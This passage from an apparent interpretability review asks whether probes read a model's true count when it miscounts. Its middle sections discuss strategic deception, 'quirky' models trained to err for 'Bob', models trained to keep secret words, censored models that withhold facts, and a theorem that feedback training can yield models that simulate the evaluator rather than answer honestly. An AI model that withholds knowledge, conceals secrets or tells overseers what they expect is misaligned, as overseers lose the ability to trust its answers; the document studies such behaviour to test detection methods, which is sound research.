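The same problem of timing arises in a network that counts objects in pictures. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, which divides a picture into square patches and keeps one state for each, plus an extra state from which the output layer computes the answer. They trained a 12-layer model on pictures of one to ten black shapes until it counted them all correctly. They then trained probes for the count and copied states between pictures with different numbers of shapes.

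| State | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the state change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch with an object, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Extra state, middle layers | Yes, above 90% | No |

In the middle layers, copying the state of one object's patch from a picture with two objects into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The patch contained the same object in both pictures, so its state must have carried some information about the rest of the picture. In the final layers, a probe could still read the total from that patch with high accuracy, but copying its state no longer had an effect. Huang and Chang suggest that by then the network has stopped moving information from the patches to the extra state, which controls the answer in the final layers.

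A researcher who tested only the final layers would have concluded that the network doesn't use the count information in the object patches. A probe in the middle layers would have been just as misleading, because it read the count poorly where copying had the strongest effect. Copying had only a partial effect, however. In a test with three objects, it raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the patches may have carried only rough information about quantity.

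### Features that track a counter without controlling it

Researchers had found readable signals with no effect in networks trained on formal languages before Sharma and colleagues did. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns to rebuild a network's state as a sum of directions, called features, with only some of them active at a time:

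activations = ReLU(encoder × state + constant)
rebuilt state = decoder × activations + constant

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels. Researchers look at what each feature responds to after training, rather than choosing a variable in advance.

Menon and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the Dyck language with two bracket types, on arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as `+ 3 4`, and on a small fragment of English. Parsing the arithmetic requires a count of the expressions still missing. For `+ 3 4`, the count starts at 1, rises to 2 after `+`, and falls to 1 after `3` and to 0 after `4`. Some SAE features closely matched variables like this count.

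| Language | What the feature tracks | Correlation | Effect of fixing its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Depth of 11 or more | 0.92 | Not reported |
| Brackets | No open brackets of the first type | 0.93 | Not reported |
| Arithmetic | Exactly one expression missing | 0.97 | None |
| English | Adjectives | 0.99 | None |

The researchers tested a feature by fixing its activation at a chosen value, rebuilding the state and letting the network continue. In one arithmetic example, four expressions were missing. Setting the feature for "exactly one missing" to its maximum should have made the network stop after one expression, but it still wrote four. In English, changing the adjective feature had essentially no effect on which kinds of words came next.

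Menon and colleagues avoided the timing problem by intervening after the first layer, before the second layer's attention acted. Their null result is still ambiguous. The arithmetic feature detects only one value of the counter, and other features may carry the rest. If so, fixing that one feature gives the network contradictory information, and its output may follow the majority of the features. The second layer could also recount from the symbols. In English, the SAE allowed up to 128 features to be active at once, so changing one may have been too small a change to affect the output. The study is relevant to bracket depth only by analogy, because it reports no such test for the bracket features.

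The researchers then tried to train SAEs whose features do have effects. They added a term to the training objective that compares two tokens with activations a₁ and a₂ and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1:

output(λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₂) ≈ λ × output(a₁) + (1 − λ) × output(a₂)

Moving activations a fraction of the way from one set to another should then move the output the same fraction of the way. In English, this worked for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely, as expected, because only nouns can follow adjectives in this language. The new SAEs yielded no interpretable features for brackets or arithmetic.

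Menon and colleagues attribute this to how the second layer uses each kind of information. The new objective rewards simple, nearly linear effects, which the MLP can produce. In this fragment of English, the words that may follow an adjective are always the same, so the MLP can handle them without using earlier words. Brackets and arithmetic depend on attention, which is much less linear. If this explanation is right, a method that searches for features with direct effects on the output would tend to miss depth even in a network that uses it to direct attention.

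### What later studies of features found

Later work on larger models suggests that Menon and colleagues may have intervened on the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well each feature matched the input and how strongly it promoted related words in the output. Few features scored highly on both. Features in early layers mostly tracked the input, while those in late layers mostly affected the output. One feature that responded to the word "primary" couldn't sensibly steer the text towards that word. Another had no clear match with its input but reliably made the model write about hair.

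Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Menon and colleagues had chosen theirs by correlation with the input, which on this evidence is a poor predictor of a feature's effect. But a feature with a low output score may still be used. Features in the middle layers had low input and output scores, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they play intermediate roles. One would expect a depth signal that directs attention to be among them.

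In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of feature, which responds to a single word. They deleted such features in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of these layers, deletion lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than deleting comparable features did. The effects were often small. For ordinary nouns, the average drop was 0.06, and only 13% of features changed the score by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.52, and 58% of features changed the score by more than 0.1.

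Whether a feature appears necessary also depends partly on the SAE. With one family of SAEs, used on two models, the word's rank barely changed after 96% to 98% of deletions. With another family, used on two Gemma 2 models, this happened after 62% to 71%. Some of the gap may come from the models, but Cho and colleagues also found differences between SAEs trained on the same model.

A small experiment shows how a tool can produce a false null result. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress its inputs into eight dimensions and then reproduce them. The network learned to represent 22 of the inputs, and it used all 22, since its whole task was to reproduce its inputs. A well-trained SAE found a close match for each, but intervening on two of the matches had no effect because they never became active when the input was present. In a poorly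 trained SAE, this was true of 17. Deleting some features changed nothing while adding them changed the output strongly, so they failed one causal test and passed another.

These studies make it harder to infer from Menon and colleagues' results that the arithmetic network did not use its counter. They also support the sceptics' main point, because a feature can match a variable almost perfectly and still reveal little about how the network uses that variable.

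### Does knowing require use?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for saying that a network's states represent a property. The states must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the states must in principle be able to misrepresent the property.

The second condition ties use to a particular task. A network might not use bracket depth to choose the type of a closing bracket but still use it to help decide whether the string may end. In the Shuffle languages, by contrast, Singh found that removing a depth direction ruined the predictions. A network may therefore represent depth for one purpose and merely contain information about it for another.

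Harding also defines use over a whole task rather than a single answer. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that miscount apples, is right for lists of up to eight but answers 14 for ten. If its internal count produces the right answers on short lists, the count could meet the condition even though it doesn't determine the answer for ten. If the count plays no part in any of the answers, the model doesn't represent the number of apples in Harding's sense, so its wrong answer isn't a failure to express a number it represents.

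A stricter standard would require the count to affect the particular answer. A model could still know the count and answer wrongly, for instance by always subtracting two. But if the count had no effect on the answer, the model would not know it, however well a probe could read it. This would rule out many cases that interest people who study hidden knowledge. Someone who refuses to answer a question, or gives the same reply whatever the truth is, may still know the answer.

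Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) allow for this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They list four requirements for treating an internal signal as a belief: it should be accurate on suitable questions, logically coherent, uniform across subjects, and used. All four come in degrees, and the last requires only that the model *tend* to use the signal when producing output. They point out that having more true beliefs would help both a model that aims to deceive and one that aims to tell the truth, although the two would behave quite differently. A model's output depends on its beliefs and on other things, so a belief need not show up in any given answer.

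*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an experiment that contains both kinds of case. The prompt gave a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asked for it. Training rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. One version of Gemma-2-9B learned to give rivals the wrong bit every time. To do so, it has to start from the right bit and reverse it, so even its false answers depend on the truth. This version would therefore pass the strict test.

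Two other models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give allies the correct bit every time but to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so their answers to rivals were wrong about half the time. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation still ranked the bit perfectly when a rival asked. Because the answer to a rival doesn't depend on the bit, the strict test would class the bit as unknown. That seems wrong, since the same model gives the correct bit to the next ally who asks.

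This case supports the reply to the sceptics, but it doesn't show that probes can be relied on by themselves. The bit was written in the prompt, and Jayabahu warns that the probe may be reading a leftover copy of it. The best evidence that these models had access to the bit is their truthful answers to allies. A probe alone could not have distinguished a model that withholds the bit from one that cannot act on it.

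The more permissive standard counts a signal as knowledge if the model would use it in other circumstances, so a researcher has to find those circumstances. If no one has observed the model acting on the signal, the researcher can't tell whether the model is withholding knowledge or the signal is a by-product.

Such circumstances may be easy to find for miscounted lists. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for a list of ten apples but 10 for ten copies of the digit 1. If the count that a probe reads from the apple prompt is the same signal that produces the right answer for the digits, there is a good case that the model knew there were ten apples. If the model counts the digits in some other way, it might not use its readable count of the apples at all.

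## The view that only models built to withhold can test detection methods

Suppose that Llama-3.2-1B uses its count of the apples, but a late step makes the answer wrong. The model would then know, in a fairly demanding sense, that there are ten. It would still be an odd test for methods that claim to detect hidden knowledge, because it tries to count and fails, and nothing suggests that it is hiding anything. The systems that people worry about could give the right answer but don't, and a method that detects failed attempts might miss withheld answers.

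### Failing and withholding

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes and falsehoods that a model produces without aiming to mislead. The paper illustrates the idea with a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but this is still instinct. Only the poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player chooses it for what the opponent will come to believe and would play differently against an opponent with other beliefs. A model that answers 8 when asked to count ten apples falls outside this scale.

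Telling a habit from a strategy requires experiments. A dog that whines at the door when it just wants to play may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who has clearly stopped believing it, that suggests a habit. A similar test for a language model would vary what the prompt reveals about the person asking and check whether the answers change.

This matters for detection because Smith and colleagues expect each of the simpler kinds of deception to have its own mechanism. A detector tuned on reflexes or mistakes might therefore miss bluffs, or vice versa. They argue that nobody can check whether detectors carry over from one kind to another, because researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception. They don't claim that detectors will fail to carry over.

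A miscount and a withheld answer may also leave different traces in a model's internal state. A model has to process the list to give a count at all, so its state probably contains something close to the correct number. A model that refuses or gives a stock reply may never retrieve the answer it is withholding. A method that reads answers from internal states could therefore work well on counting tasks but fail when a model withholds an answer in this way.

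### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen and colleagues built 96 "quirky" models to test detection methods by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name Bob does. For example, when Bob appears in an addition problem, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When Bob appears in a question about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the model bases its answer on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

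The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob's mistakes, while one that had learned to track the truth would not. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovers:

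share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained to predict the truth on Alice's prompts. The best method, which uses the model's states after each of the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. In addition problems, for example, a question counts as easy if the smaller number is small. This split is closer to the situation that matters for oversight, where people can check the easy answers but not the hard ones. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Recovery ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging whether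 a review is positive, excluding two question sets whose floor and ceiling were too close to give a stable figure.

Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on familiar questions. This rule needs no correct answers for Bob, so it can be used when the truth is unknown.

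Only some of Bob's mistakes depend on the truth. A model has to work out the right sum to recognise one whose first digit is one too high, but it can look for the word "not" without knowing whether the sentences contradict each other. Yet in the easy-to-hard test, the best method recovered 81% of the gap on addition and 86% on contradictions, so the truth was about equally readable in both cases.

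The study also tested an anomaly detector, which learns what the probe scores normally look like on Alice's easy questions, without any examples of wrong answers, and flags anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The detector may be partly reacting to the name itself, since every question it should flag contains "Bob". With the best probing method, it scored between 0.75 and 0.90 on three question sets where the name hardly changed the model's behaviour, and near 1 on the rest. It therefore seems to respond mainly to the changed behaviour but partly to something else.

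It's doubtful that the quirky models withhold anything. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar model, trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. They think it's more likely that the model has a conditioned response than that it wants Alice to believe something. Some of Bob's prompts also ask whether Bob thinks something is true, such as that a city is a state's capital. A model that has learned Bob's opinions can answer such a question honestly and still score as untruthful.

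### Models that keep a secret

Other researchers have trained models to conceal a particular fact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never says it, even if the player guesses right. The word does not appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

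The researchers tried to recover each word from ten of the model's responses. Black-box methods use only a model's input and output text, while white-box methods also use its internal states. The table gives the share of models for which at least one of the ten attempts found the word.

| Method | Type | One guess per attempt | Five guesses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | Black-box | 0% | Not reported |
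| Most effective prompting method | Black-box | 70% | Not reported |
| Another model guessing from the hints | Black-box | 95% | Not reported |
| Logit lens | White-box | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | White-box | 35% | 55% |

Five guesses in each of ten attempts can produce 50 candidate words, so the logit lens's 75% is not comparable with the 95% in the row for another model. That 95% also shows a weakness of the test, which is that a good guesser can work out the secret from the hints without using the internal states.

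A few months later, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, in which they trained models to conceal a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret with or without help from each method. On direct questions about the secret, the best black-box methods scored above 90% for the instruction and the gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in those two cases, but less. None of the methods did well on the secret word.

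Their explanation for the weaker white-box results supports the distinction between failing and withholding. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so these methods had nothing to detect in many refusals. On ordinary requests, where the model uses the secret to write its reply, the same methods clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. A model that miscounts a list is more like a model answering an ordinary request, because it has to work with the relevant information. Reading counts from a model's internals is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on refusals.

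### What makes a valid model organism

A model built to withhold can still be a bad test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria, and compare each organism with the model it started from:

- The planted behaviour appears reliably when its trigger is present, and not otherwise.
- The model keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
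- Its written reasoning and internal states carry no obvious marks of the extra training.

They test the written reasoning, for example, by asking a language model to distinguish the organism's solutions to school maths problems from the original model's. The organism passes if the language model does no better than chance.

Many published organisms do badly on these measures. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. These models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining them on the same rules with a different method recovered much of the loss.

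The damage may also make detection methods look worse than they are. Among 19 models from another collection, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This evidence is limited because the models share only three planted behaviours and a few training methods.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set out three requirements specific to model organisms that withhold knowledge. The model should withhold only what its overseer couldn't find out independently (selectivity), keep withholding it when people try to get the answer (robustness), and still have the knowledge (retention). A method's success on an organism that gives in easily is weak evidence for the method, and its failure on one that has lost the knowledge is weak evidence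 against it. The researchers built an organism from which knowledge is harder to elicit than from earlier ones.

Even this model organism may not reason about its overseer. Finke and colleagues classified problems as easy or hard by type, so a model could appear selective by learning which types to withhold on, without judging what the overseer would notice.

Miscounting models meet some of the criteria in these lists but not others. They meet those for general ability and naturalness because no one has altered them. They aren't selective, since they miscount lists that any questioner could count. They aren't robust either, because rewording the question gets the right answer from Llama-3.2-3B. Retention is disputed. Finke and colleagues check it by looking for the right answer in the model's written reasoning, which the overseer in their set-up doesn't see. When a model outputs only a single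 number, researchers can examine only its internal state.

### Is planted behaviour realistic?

Defenders of counting tasks can reply that planted behaviour may be a poor guide to behaviour that arises on its own. In an earlier draft of their second study, for example, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without any unrelated conversation. This biased the models' internal states towards the secret and made the white-box methods look unrealistically effective. For the revised version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. They had trained the first study's models on the guessing game alone, so that study's logit lens results may be inflated too.

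Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 models of about 1 billion parameters. They adjusted each method so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.

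| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original training data (one of the seven) | 10.8% |
| Learned from the outputs of another model with the quirk | 16.3% |

The same behaviour can thus be easy or hard to find depending on how researchers planted it. Mixing in unrelated data does not reliably make it harder to find. In eight comparisons, doing so made the quirk harder to find twice, easier twice, and about the same four times, although the share of unrelated data was much lower than in the secret-keeping models. These are small models with trivial quirks, but a method's score on organisms built in one way is clearly weak evidence of how it will perform on organisms built in another.

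Some models withhold knowledge even though no researcher planted the behaviour. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor political topics. These models often give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. Ordinary questioning of one model brought out 26% of the relevant facts over ten responses, and the best method brought out 73%. None of the methods supplied the facts, so the model must already have had them.

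Methods that succeeded on planted secrets did not always work on censored models. One black-box method scored above 90% on two of the secret-keeping families but made the censored models' answers less honest than ordinary questioning did. Other methods worked well. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own responses as if another model had written them, it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated material did nearly as well as this method in the smaller of two models, but worse in the larger one.

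The disadvantage of censored models is that the right answers can't be computed the way a count can. To estimate them, the researchers extracted more than 1,500 facts from the responses of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check them. They also left out responses that were partly true and partly false when they scored the lie detectors.

Smith and colleagues point out that planting a belief in a model by fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the model holds it. Researchers still have to test for the belief in much the same way as in any other model, and this gets harder the better the model conceals it. In one such test, Cywiński and colleagues asked a model trained to keep a word secret for hints about any word it chose, and it usually picked the secret one.

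This weakens the claim that counting has better ground truth. Knowing the exact number of items in a list doesn't show whether the model has registered that number. There is better evidence that the secret-keeping models know their secrets, because their hints and advice depend on them. For most miscounted lists, the main evidence that the model has registered the correct number comes from a probe.

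### What the impossibility result assumes

Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but their proof rests on assumptions that most counting experiments don't meet. It therefore doesn't rule out solutions that counting tasks could help to validate.

The proof concerns a model that answers questions about some quantity, and an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. It contrasts two ways of answering:

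honest answer = most probable value, given what the model observes and believes
simulated answer = most probable value, given what the evaluator observes

Suppose the evaluator counts lists of up to 20 items correctly but loses track on longer ones, and training uses only lists of up to 20. Training will give full reward both to a model that counts well and answers honestly and to a model that predicts the evaluator's answer. On a list of 25, the honest model will answer 25, while the other will give whatever number the evaluator would reach, perhaps 23.

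The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, that rewards depend only on what the evaluator can observe, and that the training method doesn't favour any one model over others that also perform perfectly in training. It concludes that such a method *may* produce the simulator. It doesn't give a probability, and it doesn't apply to a training method that favours honest models for some other reason. A companion theorem concludes that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will be a simulator.

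Using a probe to read the right count from a model that miscounts does not contradict either theorem, because both are about training with feedback on answers, whereas a probe reads internal states. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could supply feedback for training honest systems.

Such a success does not solve their problem either. For a list of ten apples, the evaluator's answer is also the true one, so an honest model that counts well and a simulator would both answer 10 and be indistinguishable. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8, so it lacks the ability that the theorems assume. By their definition, its answer could still be honest if 8 is its best guess.

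The ambiguity behind the theorem can also affect probes, because a probe trained on correct labels may learn to detect either the truth or what a person would say. Miscounted lists can separate the true count from the model's output, but not from the count a human evaluator would give. The quirky models have the same limit, because Alice's answers are both true and what a competent person would accept.

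### Comparing the cases

| | Miscounting models | Quirky and secret-keeping models | Censored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Computed exactly | Known to the researchers | Estimated from another model |
| Evidence that the model has it | Probes, and right answers to altered prompts | Right answers for Alice, or replies that depend on the secret | Occasional right answers |
| Origin of the gap | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning by researchers | Training by the developer |
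| Cause of the gap | Disputed | Learned response to a name, or learned secrecy | Learned response to certain topics |
| Could the model have answered? | Often, with a different prompt | Yes for Alice, less clear for a secret word | Sometimes |

Secret-keeping and miscounting may have more similar causes than they appear to. Cywiński and colleagues report that fine-tuning strongly suppressed the secret English word as an output, and one explanation of miscounting is that a late step suppresses the right number in a similar way. So a model trained to keep a secret may have a fault in its output rather than a policy of concealment, and a method that gets past one kind of suppression might get past the other.

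Showing that a model can answer correctly doesn't distinguish withholding from failing, because a model that miscounts can often answer correctly under other conditions. It is more useful to examine what changes the answer. Adding commas, changing the wording or giving the model room to reason can correct a miscount, but there is no evidence that who is asking or what they could find out makes a difference. Those two factors should have the most effect on the answers of a model that withholds strategically.

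By that standard, the quirky models are closer to the feared case than the miscounting ones, because their answers depend on a name. But a name is a very simple cue, and Bob gets the wrong answer whether or not anyone could catch the mistake. The view is right that success on miscounts can't establish that a method detects withholding, but it goes too far in suggesting that success on the models built so far can. Most of those models seem to follow a trained cue, and their results depend heavily on how researchers trained them. The censored models are less artificial, although they may also have just learned to react to certain topics.

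## Does a probe read the model's own count, and does the answer depend on it?

Better test lists can help show whether a probe reads a count or just something that increases with the count. Researchers have to edit the model's internal state to find out whether its answer depends on that count.

### What else a count probe could be reading

The 13 prompts used for Venkatesh's probes repeat a word 3 to 15 times, and each repetition adds one token. The count and the prompt's length therefore differ only by a constant, so we can't tell from a probe's score on these prompts which of the two it reads. Testing on a held-out prompt doesn't help, because count and length differ by the same constant there too. Shuffling the labels doesn't help either, because it breaks their link to both count and length.

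A probe could recover a count even if the network did not track one. Suppose an attention head in the first layer spreads its weight evenly over n apples and 40 other tokens. The apples' share of the weight is n/(n + 40), which rises from 0.07 for three apples to 0.27 for fifteen. This rise is almost linear, so a linear formula fitted to the share predicts n with an R² of 0.99, even on prompts left out of the fit. Venkatesh's probes on Llama-3.2-1B reach about that level after one layer.

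A linear probe can also add up the items itself if the model's state encodes each one separately, just as Pang and colleagues did the addition outside the model when they counted stones.

Small samples can also mislead, because a probe with more weights than prompts can fit any set of labels exactly. Dai and Fan, in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, therefore dismiss R² as meaningless when it is calculated on the prompts used to fit the probe. They tested their own probes on counts that were missing from the training set.

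### Reading a sum or working it out

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a similar question using addition. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and probed its state at the equals sign, just before the answer. The probes predicted the hundreds digit, where the model makes most of its errors. The model got about half of the 800 sums wrong, and the researchers trained the probes on 70% of the 800.

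One probe treats the ten digits as points on a circle. It computes two weighted sums of the state, u and v, and converts the angle of the point (u, v) into a digit:

digit = 10 × angle / 360°

In the last layers, this probe recovered the correct digit more than 90% of the time. So did a classifier with separate weights for each digit and a small neural network. The model got half of the sums wrong, so 90% accuracy overall implies at least about 80% accuracy on those sums. An ordinary linear probe, which places the digits along a straight line, did poorly at every layer. If the researchers had used only that probe, they might have concluded that the model did not encode the correct digit.

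Sun and colleagues asked whether the probes had read the correct digit or worked it out from the two numbers in the question. They trained neural-network probes to read those numbers at layer 5, where accuracy on the six individual digits was 88% to 100%. But probes predicted the sum well only in much deeper layers. The researchers argue that if the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the sum well as soon as the two numbers were readable.

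They think the probes are more likely to be refining partial and noisy information about the result, which the model's output layer fails to decode fully. They do not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

This caution is justified because the test shows only that a probe trained on 560 sums couldn't learn addition from the form in which layer 5 stores the numbers. A later layer may store them in a form that leaves the probe only an easy last step. For example, the hundreds digit of a sum is the two hundreds digits added together, plus 1 if the tens carry over. If a later layer holds the sum of the hundreds digits and the carry separately, the probe can combine them even if the model doesn't.

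The study also doesn't test whether the model's answer depends on the readable digit, since the researchers never changed the state. They did prompt the model to redo word-problem steps that an error detector flagged as suspicious. Of the 178 wrong steps it flagged, the best prompts fixed 21 (11.8%), so a readable correct digit was of little help to the model on a second attempt.

### Lists of equal length

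The simplest way to rule out length is to hold it constant. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, did this with small transformers trained on strings of four symbols, which I will write here as a, A, b and B. The model has to keep a running total x and use it to update another number, z:

- a adds 1 to x, and A subtracts 1.
- b adds the current value of x to z, and B subtracts it.

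The strings `aab`, `aba` and `baa` contain the same symbols but give z values of 2, 1 and 0. To get z right, the model has to account for how many a's came before each b. The three trained models predicted all the required numbers correctly at about 98% of positions from 17 to 100.

Zhang and Li fitted a separate probe to the first layer's output in one of these models at each of positions 32, 64 and 100, and tested the probes on 2,048 new strings. At position 64, every string is 64 symbols long, so that probe can't use length to estimate how many a's a string contains. The table shows how often the rounded estimate was exactly right when the current symbol was b.

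| Position | Number of a's | Number of A's | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 100% |

At position 64, three controls did far worse than the first-layer probe at predicting the number of a's. A probe that saw only the current symbol's initial vector was right 9.6% of the time, and a probe fitted to shuffled counts was right 10.2% of the time. Always guessing the most common count would be right about 12% of the time. A formula given the true running totals and the current symbol was right 19.6% of the time, so the first layer holds more than those totals.

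This rules out length as an explanation. It also shows that a network can hold information it doesn't need, because the answer depends only on the difference between the number of a's and the number of A's, yet the probe can read each number almost perfectly. The probe reads the difference more precisely, though, with an average error about 13 times smaller than for the number of a's.

Even when a probe can read the difference, we can't tell from that how the model stores it. Zhang and Li fitted a single probe to nine positions and got an R² above 0.99 from position 16 onwards. A probe for the difference divided by the number of symbols so far also worked well. The network could therefore be storing this average, as in the two-layer bracket design, and the first probe could be recovering the difference from it.

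To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers estimated how the first layer's attention output changes when the difference rises by one, controlling for the current symbol and other totals. They then added or subtracted twice that change at position 64, leaving the string unaltered. The predicted z moved in opposite directions after b and B, as it should if the model multiplies the current symbol by x. It moved less after a and A. The random direction used for comparison wasn't matched in length to the estimated one, and the researchers don't claim that the edit changed only the count. Still, this is much better evidence that the model uses the count than the probe scores are.

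In another of their experiments, two accurate probes gave different directions to intervene on. They trained recurrent networks to track how five objects had been shuffled, then fitted two linear classifiers for the locations of two of the objects. One classifier used the raw activations, and the other used activations rescaled so that every unit had the same spread. Both were accurate. Copying a donor's state along the first classifier's directions transferred the locations, but the second classifier's directions could have little effect on the output. Rescaling puts units that barely vary on the same scale as the rest, so a probe may rely on them even if the network hardly does.

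### Different mistakes, readable counts

Ait Hou and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether a language model still represents the correct count when it outputs a wrong one, though their lists don't hold length constant. They gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items, made up of common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. If all the models miscounted for the same reason, their mistakes should be similar.

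| Model | Accuracy at even lengths minus odd lengths (10–15 items) | Wrong answers that were too low | Most common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +40 points | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +39 points | 92% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +36 points | 75% | 12, 13, 8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +24 points | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10 points | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |
| OLMo-2-32B | +5 points | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |
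| Llama-3.1-70B | −24 points | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |

The last two columns cover common words only. Qwen2.5-32B counted all 20 lists of ten common words correctly but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Llama-3.1-70B almost always guessed too low. These patterns can vary within a model family, since Gemma-2-9B lacks the preference for even numbers found in Gemma-2-27B. Instruction tuning also affects the patterns. It widened Qwen2.5-32B's gap between even and odd lengths on common words from 47 points to 77.

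The models' answers aren't simply token counts. All seven models were 7 to 24 points more accurate on random strings than on common words, although a list of 15 random strings has about four times as many tokens. Another test included one two-word item, such as "new york", so that each list had one more chunk of text between spaces than it had items. With an even number of items, Qwen2.5-32B usually gave the number of items. With eleven items, 85% of its answers were 12. Ait Hou and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to give even numbers, but 12 is also the number of chunks. That tendency could explain both results, so the test can't show whether the model was counting items or chunks.

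The probes used 520 lists of common words and the last layer's state at the answer position. For OLMo-2-32B, the probe was right and the model wrong on 346 lists, but we would expect about 349 (0.962 × (1 − 0.302) × 520) even if the probe's correctness were unrelated to the model's. The figures for only the lists that each model got wrong are more useful.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe finds the true count on errors | Probe finds the model's answer on errors |
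|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 86% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 39% | 90% | 67% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 95% | 73% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 93% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 96% | 76% |

Always guessing the most common true count among the errors would be right only 11% to 26% of the time. In Qwen2.5-32B, the probe also stayed accurate at the lengths where the model failed. With eleven words, the probe was right 85% of the time and the model 5%. With fifteen words, the probe was right 93% of the time and the model was never right.

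The last column suggests that the true count is easier to read than the model's upcoming answer, but this comparison reflects the probe as much as the model. Llama writes 11 as a single token, so its answer follows directly from the final state at the position that produces it. If the probe reads that position, the full answer must be there, yet the probe finds it in only 76% of errors. These probes look for a quantity that rises steadily along a line, and a model's choice among a few numbers it often outputs may not have that form. As with Gemma's digits, a low score can mean that the probe is looking for the wrong form.

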